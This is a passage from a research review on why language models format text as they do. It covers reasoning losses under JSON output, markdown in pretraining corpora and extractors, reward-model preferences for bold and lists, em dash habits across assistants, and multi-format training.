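Lee and colleagues tested two ways of letting a model reason before it formats its answer. In one, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call. In the other, they switched on the model's thinking phase, in which it reasons privately before answering in the required format. Using two calls significantly improved results for 42 of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and worsened them for two. Thinking improved results for 43 combinations and worsened them for 11.

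Recovered reasoning does not explain all of the gain from the second call. On the science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher after reformatting than in free form. Copying an answer into JSON can't make it more correct, so the second call must sometimes have done more than copy, perhaps by choosing an option when the free-form answer had no final choice.

Fan's version put the free reasoning and the JSON in one reply. Haiku rose from 54% to 82%, and GPT-4o-mini from 37% to 57%. These gains are harder to interpret because the final JSON was also much simpler than the full schema. It was almost the same as the "list of steps" schema in the table above, with which Haiku scored 86% without reasoning first. The simpler schema is enough to explain Haiku's recovery, but not all of GPT-4o-mini's, since that model lost about 12 points with the list of steps and only 3 when it reasoned first.

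These recoveries show that the models knew enough mathematics to solve many of the problems they got wrong in the required format. They also show that most of the loss arises while the model is working towards the answer, not when it states it. Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they gave a second model the same free reasoning each time, it extracted the answer about as well in JSON as in plain text, or better.

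The recovery could also come from learned associations, so it doesn't show that formatting and reasoning compete for one limited capacity. If JSON in the training data mostly contained short values, a model writing JSON might tend to write short explanations, skip steps, and make more mistakes. It would then recover when it could reason in ordinary text first. There is some evidence for this explanation. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens, and right answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. This is only a correlation, and because the models sampled their answers at random, some answers would have changed on a second run in any format.

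Shorter replies can't explain the whole loss either. GPT-4o-mini used more tokens with Fan's full schema than in free form (852 against 752), though many of them went to field names and compulsory remarks. Fan examined 81 problems that models had solved only in free form. In the formatted answers, Haiku had mostly left out steps, while GPT-4o had usually chosen the right method but made arithmetic errors. Comparing JSON and free-form answers with equally long derivations could separate the two explanations. If JSON still did worse, that would favor the competition explanation. Experiments on the steps themselves would be needed to tell whether they help because of their content or just because they give the model more tokens to work with.

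The writing test suggests that the problem is broader than reasoning. Asking for LaTeX lowered the judged quality of five models' writing by 5 to 16 points, and most of the loss remained when the judge saw the text without its markup. Having the models write in plain text first and convert it in a second call reduced the loss for all five. Thinking beforehand did not reliably help, and it increased the loss for some models. A likely reason is that a model can solve a mathematics problem while thinking, before any formatting starts, but still has to compose an essay sentence by sentence in LaTeX.

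## How pretraining text is formatted and what changing it does

A common explanation of why assistants use so much markdown is that the web they learned from is full of it. Freeburg made a strong version of this claim in March 2026, describing pretraining corpora as dominated by markdown. People write GitHub documentation, Stack Overflow answers and Reddit posts in markdown, and corpus builders who select well-organized text may end up selecting markdown too. Freeburg conceded that no precise public estimate of markdown's share existed.

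John Gruber released markdown in 2004 as a tool for converting plain text into HTML, the markup language of web pages. When someone types markdown's number signs and asterisks into Stack Overflow, the site converts them to HTML before sending the page to a reader or a web archiving program. Whether those symbols reach a model therefore depends on how the builders of its training corpus convert the HTML back into text.

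### From a web page to training text

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program called an extractor strips out tags, menus and advertisements and keeps the main text. Here is a made-up page, followed by what might remain of it under three methods:

```
HTML page:
<h2>Storage</h2>
<p>Keep the seeds in a <b>dry</b> jar.</p>
<ul><li>glass jars</li><li>paper envelopes</li></ul>

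Keeping only lines that end like a sentence:
Keep the seeds in a dry jar.

Extracting to plain text:
Storage
Keep the seeds in a dry jar.
- glass jars
- paper envelopes

Converting to markdown:
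## Storage
Keep the seeds in a **dry** jar.
- glass jars
- paper envelopes
```

The sentence rule comes from C4, a web corpus used to train many early language models. C4's builders took text that Common Crawl had already extracted and kept only the lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop. They wanted to remove low-quality text, but the rule also removed most headings, because few end in a full stop. Freeburg published a history of such choices in August 2026.

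The team behind FineWeb, a later corpus, extracted text from the original HTML with the extractor trafilatura in its default plain-text mode, which removes number signs from headings but keeps a marker on list items. The DCLM team chose resiliparse because it was eight times as fast as trafilatura and led to equally good benchmark scores. The Nemotron-CC team chose jusText because it produced 28.6% more high-quality tokens. According to Freeburg, none of these teams recorded the choice as a decision about formatting.

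Meta removed all markdown markers from the training text for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, but preserved the structure of pages with mathematics and code. Freeburg quotes *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) as calling markdown "harmful to the performance" of a model trained mainly on web data, compared with plain text. The quoted passage doesn't include the size of this effect.

This makes web pages a less likely source of the markdown that Freeburg found in samples from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Either the cleaning missed some markers or the model learned markdown from other sources.

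### Where markdown does enter

Code repositories are the most direct source of markdown. A README file on GitHub is already written in markdown, so it can enter a corpus without conversion.

Some books in pretraining data got their markdown by accident. Books3, a collection of e-books, made up about 12% of the Pile, a widely used corpus from 2020. E-books store their text as HTML, and the script behind Books3 converted it with the program html2text. The script used the program's default settings, which produce markdown, so novels ended up with number signs in front of their chapter titles.

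PDFs are a more recent source of pretraining text. A PDF records how a page looks but often not which lines are headings. Corpus builders increasingly use vision models to transcribe an image of each page, and these models mark headings and lists because their task is to reproduce the document faithfully. Meanwhile, the share of books has shrunk from about 15% of the Pile to 0.2% of Dolma, an open corpus from 2024. Its successor, Dolma 3, has no separate source of books.

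Freeburg expected conversion software to invent headings in continuous prose. To test this, Freeburg typeset 50 documents with a known structure as PDFs and ran them through nine configurations of current software. On prose, the software marked slightly less structure than the originals contained, so most of the marks probably stood for real headings. But the study included no vision models, and on 18 real technical PDFs, two of the three tools produced 74% and 83% more marks per heading than on similar documents Freeburg had typeset.

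### A census of thirteen corpora

To find out how much markup corpora contain, Freeburg counted it in thirteen public ones. The main measure is clean-window survival. It divides each document into consecutive windows of a fixed length and gives the share of windows that have no heading marks, list markers, horizontal rules or quotation prefixes. Code blocks and tables don't count as markup for this purpose. Here is a toy document, with every word or mark treated as one token:

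```
Windows of 6 tokens

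## Storage Keep the seeds dry         markup
and check them once a month           clean
Old seeds sprout slowly or never      clean
- paper envelopes - glass jars        markup

Clean-window survival = 2 / 4 = 0.50
```

With windows of 12 tokens, both windows would contain markup and survival would be zero. A document shorter than one window contributes nothing to the score. The census used windows of 8,192 tokens, a common sequence length in pretraining:

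| Corpus | Median document, in tokens | Documents with any markup | Documents with a markdown heading | Clean-window survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web) | 244 | 4.0% | 0.02% | 0.889 |
| Dolma, Common Crawl part (web) | 426 | 2.9% | 0.02% | 0.823 |
| RedPajama v2 (web) | 555 | 5.7% | 0.08% | 0.706 |
| FineWeb (web) | 388 | 21.5% | 0.12% | 0.603 |
| Nemotron-CC (web) | 328 | 10.7% | 0.07% | 0.568 |
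| DCLM (web) | 614 | 27.2% | 0.98% | 0.505 |
| The Pile (web, code, books and more) | 390 | 15.1% | 3.97% | 0.301 |
| Dolma, books | 77,297 | 33.0% | 0.75% | 0.866 |
| FinePDFs | 1,230 | 56.5% | 7.63% | 0.522 |
| Dolma 3, PDFs transcribed by a vision model | 5,056 | 74.0% | 33.3% | 0.153 |
| UK parliamentary debates | 45,251 | 23.6% | 0.00% | 0.930 |
| YouTube transcripts | 1,779 | 0.1% | 0.00% | 0.996 |
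| Scanned books from before 1929 | 135,399 | 92.5% | 10.11% | 0.413 |

Survival was 0.889 for C4 and 0.153 for the Dolma 3 PDFs, but both numbers should be read with caution. When Freeburg measured the PDFs again, survival was 0.271 in one sample and 0.296 in a larger one, still the lowest in the census. There is no record of how the original run sampled seven of the first ten corpora, so nobody can reproduce those rows exactly.

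A typical C4 document fills about one thirtieth of a window. In a second sample of 17,563 C4 documents, Freeburg found only 23 full windows. The survival figure therefore describes the rare long pages in C4, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the ordinary ones.

A text with little markup can also have low survival, because one bullet disqualifies a whole window. If marks fell at random, an average of fewer than two per 8,192 tokens would bring survival down to 0.153. Real marks cluster, so the PDFs probably have more than that. When Freeburg wrote the headings of fifteen narrative works in markdown, only 2.6% of windows were clean, even though the marks made up well under a thousandth of the tokens.

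The shares of documents with markup are better evidence, and they strongly suggest that the web is not saturated with markdown. In the six web corpora, fewer than 1% of documents have a markdown heading. FineWeb's documents have some form of markup far more often than they have headings, which is consistent with an extractor that keeps list markers and drops number signs. Markdown is common in the transcribed PDFs, and headings are also more frequent in the Pile, which includes code repositories and Books3. It would be more accurate to say that markdown reaches models mainly through particular sources.

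The census can't show how much markdown the newest commercial models were trained on, since their developers don't publish their corpora. Its definition of markup also doesn't mention bold type, which assistants use heavily. In a corpus with billions of documents, 0.12% is still millions of examples, and even a rare mark can influence a model a great deal if it reliably indicates what follows.

When a model sees these marks during training may also matter. Olmo 3, an open model, had a final stage of training on long texts, and about a third of the tokens in that stage came from a pool of almost entirely transcribed PDFs. Nobody has tested whether marks in this stage affect a model more than the same marks earlier in training.

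### Deleting a heading and changing its notation

Freeburg's comparison of markdown, bare and deleted chapter headings can show whether a trained model uses the formatting marks, which a corpus count can't. It covered 21 narrative and argumentative works, and included a deleted-heading version only for the twelve whose chapter headings were just labels.

The base models predicted the same passages of ordinary prose in each version. There were 169 passages, 88 of them from works with a deleted-heading version. Difficulty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the real text, divided by the text's length in bytes (roughly, letters). The figures below are this value multiplied by 1,000.

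Each model predicted every passage twice, after 768 tokens of preceding text and after 7,936. The fall in difficulty between the two is the benefit of long context. In the table, the middle column gives the change in difficulty itself, and the last column gives the change in that benefit, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Base model | Extra difficulty when the heading is deleted | Change in the benefit of long context when a markdown heading becomes a bare line |
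|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.466 (0.159 to 0.770) | +0.040 (−0.083 to 0.157) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.223 (0.017 to 0.436) | +0.049 (−0.089 to 0.201) |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.571 (0.195 to 1.011) | −0.007 (−0.120 to 0.107) |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.578 (0.288 to 0.849) | −0.069 (−0.178 to 0.037) |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.459 (0.123 to 0.883) | −0.153 (−0.319 to 0.006) |

Deleting the headings made the prose harder to predict for all five models, while the intervals for changing the notation all include zero. The effect of deletion is small, about 1% to 3% of the improvement from the additional 7,168 tokens of context, which lowered difficulty by 19 to 24 of the same units.

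The two columns measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Freeburg also reports how the change of notation affected difficulty. The bare line made the prose very slightly easier to predict for four of the five models, by 0.04 to 0.10, and slightly harder for the largest. All five intervals again include zero. For a sixth model, SmolLM3 3B, bare headings made the text easier to predict by 0.152 (0.025 to 0.304), while deleting the headings made it harder by 0.370. Any effect of notation is small, but it may not be zero in every model.

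Deleting headings matters mostly at the start of a chapter, which the averages don't show. Freeburg had Qwen3 1.7B predict all of *Moby-Dick* with and without its chapter headings. Removing them made the text harder to predict by 33.5 units over the first 16 tokens of a chapter, 8.5 over the next 48 and 3.0 from there to token 256. The difference disappeared after about a thousand tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, 33.5 units means that the model gave each of those first 16 tokens about an eighth less probability on average. A second book, a work of science from 1883, showed the same pattern, with an initial increase about twice as large. The heading seems to help a model adjust to a new chapter until the chapter's own text provides the same help.

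Comparing deletion with substitution separates the effect of structure from the effect of one kind of mark. Replacing "## CHAPTER IV." with "CHAPTER IV." removes the markdown but keeps the information that a chapter starts here. Deleting the line removes both, and only deletion consistently hurt performance. If the models had relied on the number signs, the substitution should have hurt performance too.

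The test shows that models can use a heading without markdown. It doesn't show that they understand where a chapter begins beyond recognizing the heading, because the bare line is still a visible cue. A useful further test would be to put a false chapter heading in the middle of a scene. A model that relied only on the heading would predict the next sentences as if a new chapter had begun, while one that also followed the story should quickly return to predicting the same scene.

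Freeburg also had four of the base models continue the books, to see whether they would add markdown that the books' authors hadn't written. They hardly ever did, but this is weak evidence because the models always chose the likeliest token, and at least 84% of the continuations in every condition got stuck in repetition. When the two smallest models sampled tokens at random instead, they wrote fluently. After a deleted chapter label, one of them wrote no new heading in 31 attempts and the other wrote one, which was really a numbered note.

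This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining gives models a general tendency to write markdown. But the test is narrow, because markdown would be out of place in a nineteenth-century novel. A model that had learned to match its formatting to the type of document would continue a novel in plain prose and might still answer a technical question in bullets.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) has broader evidence on how base models format their output. The researchers replaced every word in models' responses with "xxx", leaving only the markdown, and trained a classifier to tell which of four models had written each response. It was right 77.7% of the time for instruction-trained models and 38.5% for base models. Guessing would give 25%. They suggest that base models mostly write plain text, but the accuracy alone can't confirm this, since base models that all used markdown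 heavily in the same way would be just as hard to tell apart.

### Training on the output of different extractors

To find out what formatting in the corpus does to a model, researchers have to change the corpus and train again. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, did so with web pages that contained tables of data. They ran three extractors on the same pages and trained models with 7 billion parameters on mixtures of the results and ordinary web text. They then asked the models questions about Wikipedia tables, scoring how far the words of each answer overlapped with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

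| Extractor | What it does to tables | Score with 10% table pages | With 20% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates cells with spaces, sometimes merging columns | 10.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| trafilatura | Writes markdown tables, sometimes losing the contents of cells | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| jusText | Usually removes tables | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A model trained on twice as much web text, with no added table pages, scored 1.1. The main comparison uses the 20% mixture, but the extractors ranked in the same order at every proportion. Li and colleagues also checked whether trafilatura's tables did badly only because the ordinary web text in the mixture came from resiliparse. When they used trafilatura for both parts, the score was still only 2.7.

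Li and colleagues tested whether models learn tables mainly as patterns of marks, in which case training on markdown tables should help most with markdown tables. They gave every question in seven formats, including markdown, HTML and JSON. Each model did best with the format closest to its training text, which was spaces for the resiliparse model and markdown for the trafilatura model. But the resiliparse model scored highest in all seven formats, including markdown. What the models had learned also carried over well to formats that didn't match their training text, except JSON.

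The preferences suggest that the format of pretraining text can influence which prompt format a model handles best. The transfer suggests that the model also learned something about tables that didn't depend on the marks, such as how to find the value for a given row and column.

The experiment can't show that markdown tables are worse to learn from, because trafilatura also lost content. On one page about a Pokémon character, resiliparse kept a long table of moves and their properties, though it ran some columns together. Trafilatura kept the column names but almost none of the entries, so a model couldn't learn to look up values from that table, however clear the markdown was.

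The token totals don't resolve this either. The table pages came to 62 billion tokens with resiliparse, 59 billion with trafilatura and 21 billion with jusText. The first two totals are close, but markdown's vertical bars and dashes use tokens of their own, so the content could still differ. Li and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

Their experiment on code comes a little closer to changing only the format. On the pages they inspected, jusText often dropped blocks of code. Trafilatura kept code but collapsed its line breaks and indentation, and resiliparse preserved them. Li and colleagues trained models on these pages together with properly formatted source code, then asked them to write short programs:

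| Extractor for the code pages | Average over five languages, continuing from a partly trained model | Python only | Average, training from scratch | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
| trafilatura | 24.0% | 28.0% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| jusText | 21.4% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| No code pages | 22.5% | 28.1% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse's better spacing may help in languages where line breaks and indentation matter. The Python results don't support this, since indentation is part of Python's grammar and the model trained on trafilatura's damaged code still did better in Python both times. Perhaps the models had already learned Python's formatting from the properly formatted source code, which made up at least a quarter of the mixture. These are single training runs, so small differences may also be due to chance.

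Extractors also affect which pages end up in a corpus. Corpus builders filter pages for quality after extraction, and a page may pass the filter with one extractor and fail with another. In Li and colleagues' main web experiment, only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Two models built from the same web data with different extractors may therefore have trained on largely different pages.

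Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, found that a model trained on a markdown corpus scored higher than one trained on plain extracted text, which seems to contradict Meta's finding that markdown hurts performance. They used a small language model to pick out the main content of web pages, then converted that content to markdown. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the result averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.74% for one trained on text that trafilatura extracted from the same crawls. The gap varied during training, and near the end, at 54.5 billion tokens, the trafilatura model was very slightly ahead.

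The markdown corpus's documents were also 1.16 times as long on average, and the new extractor preserved code and formulas much better. Another language model preferred the extractor's version of a page 72% of the time, mostly when that version was longer. Better content could easily outweigh a small harm from the marks, so the results of Meta and of Ma and colleagues are compatible.

*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two averages, to two decimal places, for models trained on text from a similar extractor. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this is probably the same experiment rather than a replication.

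### An experiment that would change only the format

To separate the effects of format from those of content, researchers could extract and filter the pages once, then write out the remaining text in several formats. One corpus would have its headings, lists and tables in markdown. Another would have the same words in the same order, but with unmarked headings and with table cells separated by spaces. Markdown takes more tokens, so researchers would need to compare models trained on the same documents and also models trained on the same number of tokens.

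Freeburg has designed a related experiment but hasn't run it. One model would learn from books with markdown headings, another from the same books with the headings deleted, and a third from a set in which half the books have headings. Freeburg estimates that training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each would take about two days on 64 processors. The comparison would test Freeburg's suspicion that headings weaken a model's ability to follow unmarked prose.

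Testing whether markdown in the corpus makes models write markdown would require a model trained on the version with bare headings, which none of the three models would be. Researchers could give this model and the markdown model identical post-training, then count the markdown in their answers and measure how much their scores vary with prompt layout. If the two models differed before post-training but not after, the formatting of the pretraining text would matter little to users. If the difference remained, the corpus would be a cause of models' tendency to write markdown, even though most web text in it contains none.

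## How post-training sets a model's formatting

Post-training can strengthen, weaken or replace the formatting habits a model learned from its pretraining corpus. Some of these changes are deliberate, since developers choose the layout of the demonstrations they train the model on. But preference training can also teach formatting that developers didn't intend, because raters' choices reflect an answer's layout as well as its content.

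### How a slight preference can become a habit

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be people or other language models. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice. They usually use the Bradley-Terry formula:

```
P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
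```

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 raises an answer's chance to 55%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

The assistant then learns to write answers that score highly. Developers usually also penalize it for moving far from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, each answer's final probability would be proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

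Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can give an answer in plain text or give the same words with the key terms in bold. It starts by using bold 20% of the time. The reward model scores the bold version 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a rater who would choose it 55% of the time. With β at 0.1:

```
Starting odds of bold        0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
Effect of the reward         exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.4
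Final odds of bold           0.25 × 7.4 = 1.85
Final probability of bold    1.85 / 2.85 = 65%
```

A rater's slight preference for bold type can therefore produce an assistant that uses it in most answers. Real training falls short of this ideal case, but the arithmetic shows how a weak preference can grow. Bold type can also be added to almost any answer, whereas better content is hard to find. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason training tends to amplify formatting.

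### Which marks raters and reward models favor

Zhang and colleagues made the first broad measurement of these preferences. They began with about 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. The winning answers were longer on average (192 words versus 160) and more often contained bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's choices in another dataset mostly favored the same features, but more strongly, and also favored emojis and links. The votes are weak evidence that people like formatting for its own sake, because the better chatbots may also have used more formatting.

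A second test avoided this problem, though it had no human raters. The researchers took answers that contained a certain mark, removed the mark, and checked which version each model rated higher. They used 200 pairs for each kind of mark. A rater with no preference would choose the marked version about half the time:

| Model that rated the answers | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
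| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven strongly favored bold type, but three of them usually marked answers down for emojis. Zephyr did not favor bold or lists, possibly because its training data came from GPT-4 ratings that scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. ArmoRM also scores several qualities separately, but it was neutral about lists and not about bold. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove other biases, favored lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

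These percentages measure how often a model preferred the marked version, not how strongly. A reward model that always gave bold type a tiny bonus would score 100% here, even if the bonus never outweighed a difference in content. Such a bonus is more of a concern in training than in ranking answers, because training can amplify it until the model uses bold type routinely.

### A few hundred biased examples

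To find out how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair that contained bold type or lists from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in one of these marks and the marked answer always won. This is how often the resulting reward models chose the marked version:

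| Share of added pairs | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because nothing else in the added pairs explains the choice, and the cleaned dataset contains no examples in which an answer with bold or a list loses. The formatting is a rare but perfectly reliable cue, like the phrase "[2 marks]" in the earlier example of exam pages. In ordinary preference data, well-formatted answers sometimes lose, so 500 pairs would probably have less influence.

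The preference then carried over to assistants. The researchers used four of their reward models, including the one with no added pairs, to train Llama 3 8B Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers. The assistant already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more after training with any of the four. Even the cleaned reward model, which preferred bold only slightly (57.5%), had this effect.

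Methods that repeatedly score the assistant's newest answers increased formatting more than training on one fixed batch did. After a first round on 20,000 pairs, an assistant used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 pairs in a single batch, and later rounds increased its formatting further.

Removing the preference is harder than adding it. When the researchers deleted all pairs with bold or lists, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became worse at judging difficult answers. A better method trained the reward model to give two scores, one that tracked the number of bold words and list items and one that was kept unrelated to them. With only the second score, the model chose bold 50.5% of the time instead of 89.0%, and lists 53.0% instead of 92.5%, with almost no loss of quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025)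 reports the same 89.0% and 92.5% for a standard reward model, so it probably reuses these results and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

### Whether readers want the formatting

A reward model's preference for lists is a mistake only if readers don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of models and people. A language model rewrote answers as lists and then rewrote the lists as prose, so that both versions were rewrites. Reward models and commercial models acting as judges chose the lists 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on only about 15% of the pairs, so people must usually have preferred the lists too. This was the lowest disagreement among the five features studied. For vague answers and for jargon, it was above 50%.

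In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The answers also differed in content, so even raters who strongly preferred lists would sometimes have chosen the answer without one. The 65.5% figure therefore doesn't establish that the models exaggerated a moderate human preference.

Reward models have more difficulty when people prefer the plainer answer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected Arena votes in which the winning answer was shorter and had no more markdown than its rival. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs, and four of the five did worse than chance. Low scores are likely on this sample because it includes only pairs where preferring the longer or more formatted answer gives the wrong result. The sample also doesn't separate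 length from markdown, so the models may have been responding mainly to length.

Arena's operators have tried to separate the two. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a ranking that adjusts for style. The site already used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses. They added terms for the differences in length, headings, bold type and lists:

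```
log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B
                          + c1 × length difference
                          + c2 × heading difference
                          + c3 × bold difference
                          + c4 × list difference
```

The length difference is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens give a value of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the coefficients from the votes, and the adjusted model strengths determine the ranking. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

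Length had by far the largest effect. In an April 2025 version, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues reported coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type, with a slightly negative one for emojis. Much of what people call a preference for markdown may therefore be a preference for long answers, which also tend to have more headings and bullets. These results are observational, as both teams acknowledge. Long answers may win because they contain more useful material, in which case adjusting for length would remove part of a chatbot's real advantage.

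The small coefficient for bold type is compatible with a reward model that chooses bold 98% of the time. The two answers in the reward-model test had identical words, so even a slight preference for bold could decide the result. Arena voters compare answers that differ in many ways, and a few bold words rarely matter as much as the other differences.

Adjusting rankings for style has since become normal practice. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar correction for length and markdown in a rival ranking from September 2025, and LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-adjusted ranking as Arena's default in October 2026.

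### Twelve assistants and the em dash

If post-training sets formatting habits, assistants from different companies should have different habits, and some habits should resist instructions more than others. Freeburg tested this with the twelve assistants that wrote essays with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction did not always remove em dashes, the long dashes that separate parts of a sentence, along with the headings and bullets. These are rates per 1,000 words for seven of the assistants:

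| Assistant | Markdown features, no instruction | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

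For comparison, eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was well above that average but within the human range. In another test, an explicit ban on em dashes cut GPT-4.1's rate to 3.86 and DeepSeek V3's to 1.57, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them altogether.

Freeburg explains models' use of the em dash as a residue of markdown. Markdown uses hyphens for bullets and rows of hyphens for dividing lines, so a model may learn that dashes mark boundaries. When it has to write prose, it can still mark them with em dashes, which are ordinary punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens this tendency.

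The evidence for this is thin. Across the twelve assistants, the correlation between markdown and em dashes in the unrestricted essays is about 0.57, which loosely fits the idea. But the sample is small, the assistants are not independent because they come from only five companies, and Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes with hardly any markdown. The instruction also included the phrase "flowing prose paragraphs", which might reduce em dashes for reasons unrelated to markdown. Using that phrase without the ban on markdown would have tested whether it does.

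The comparison before and after post-training is even weaker evidence. The base Llama 3.1 8B model produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, while the assistant built from it produced 5 in 9,241. The base model also produced four em dashes and the assistant none, but all four could have come from one or two of the ten samples. The markdown counts are unstable too, because the same assistant used markdown more than three times as often in the main experiment, where it ran on different software.

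Other explanations are that models learned the em dash from digitized nineteenth-century books, an idea Freeburg credits to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, and that raters associate it with educated writing. Freeburg considers both compatible with the markdown account, but concedes that the account is hard to falsify, because post-training could explain both frequent em dashes, by amplifying the tendency, and none at all, by suppressing it. The account also assumes a corpus full of markdown, which the census of public corpora does not support for web text.

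Assistants use anywhere from zero to more than ten dashes per 1,000 words, although their developers all train on large amounts of web text. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's rate fell by almost seven eighths, and markdown disappeared from the unrestricted essays. Post-training is the most likely cause of these differences, though the companies' corpora also differ and may have changed between versions. The earlier finding that a classifier could identify assistants from their markdown alone, but did much worse with base models, also points to post-training.

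Llama 3.1 8B is the only case here where both sides of the comparison share the same pretraining, and its post-training seems to have reduced markdown. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily increase formatting. The effect depends on what the developers and their raters reward.

### Defaults that developers choose

Developers sometimes set these habits on purpose. In early 2025, Willison's *OpenAI reasoning models* discussed OpenAI's documentation for its o1 and o3 models, which stated that the models would avoid markdown when called through the API. To turn markdown back on, a programmer had to put the phrase "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the standing instructions.

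Willison noticed o3-mini writing lists with the round bullet character instead of markdown's asterisks or hyphens, and took it for a bug. With the phrase added, the same request produced a document in proper markdown. By default, the model had kept the list structure and changed only the markup. A count of markdown features would have missed those lists, so a low count doesn't show that a model has stopped using lists. An OpenAI employee agreed that the arrangement was odd and called it a temporary measure for those models.

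Developers can also adjust an assistant's style to suit a particular audience. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena. Arena's operators then complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Chen and colleagues found that the model dropped in the ranking when they adjusted for style and emotional tone. The drop suggests that the model's style and tone had won it votes, but it doesn't show how much markdown contributed.

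A more direct approach is to reward correct formatting. *FMBench* trained four models on demonstrations and then with rewards, using 800 documents with a required markdown layout. One reward measured whether the content matched a reference document. The other was meant to measure structure, but it compared summaries of the two documents, so a missing number sign or a broken table might hardly have affected it. Training improved the match in content, and the paper reports a trade-off between content and structure. A reward that checked the markup itself would show more clearly whether the two goals conflict.

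### Training on several kinds of question

Post-training might also make a model less sensitive to the format of its prompts. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and an open question. These formats differ in question type rather than layout, and the open questions are also harder than the multiple-choice ones because they remove the options.

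They trained GLM4-9B, an open model, on some of the questions and tested it on others. Each question had three wordings per type, and the model had to answer at least two of them correctly for that type to count as solved:

| Training | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Every question in all four types | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
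| A random 30% in all four types, the rest multiple choice | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| Multiple choice only, as much data as the row above | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last two rows are the important comparison because the amount of training is the same in both. Extra multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice accuracy but not the share of questions that the model solved in all four types. Training on a variety of question types did raise that share, and the same was true of Llama 3.1 8B.

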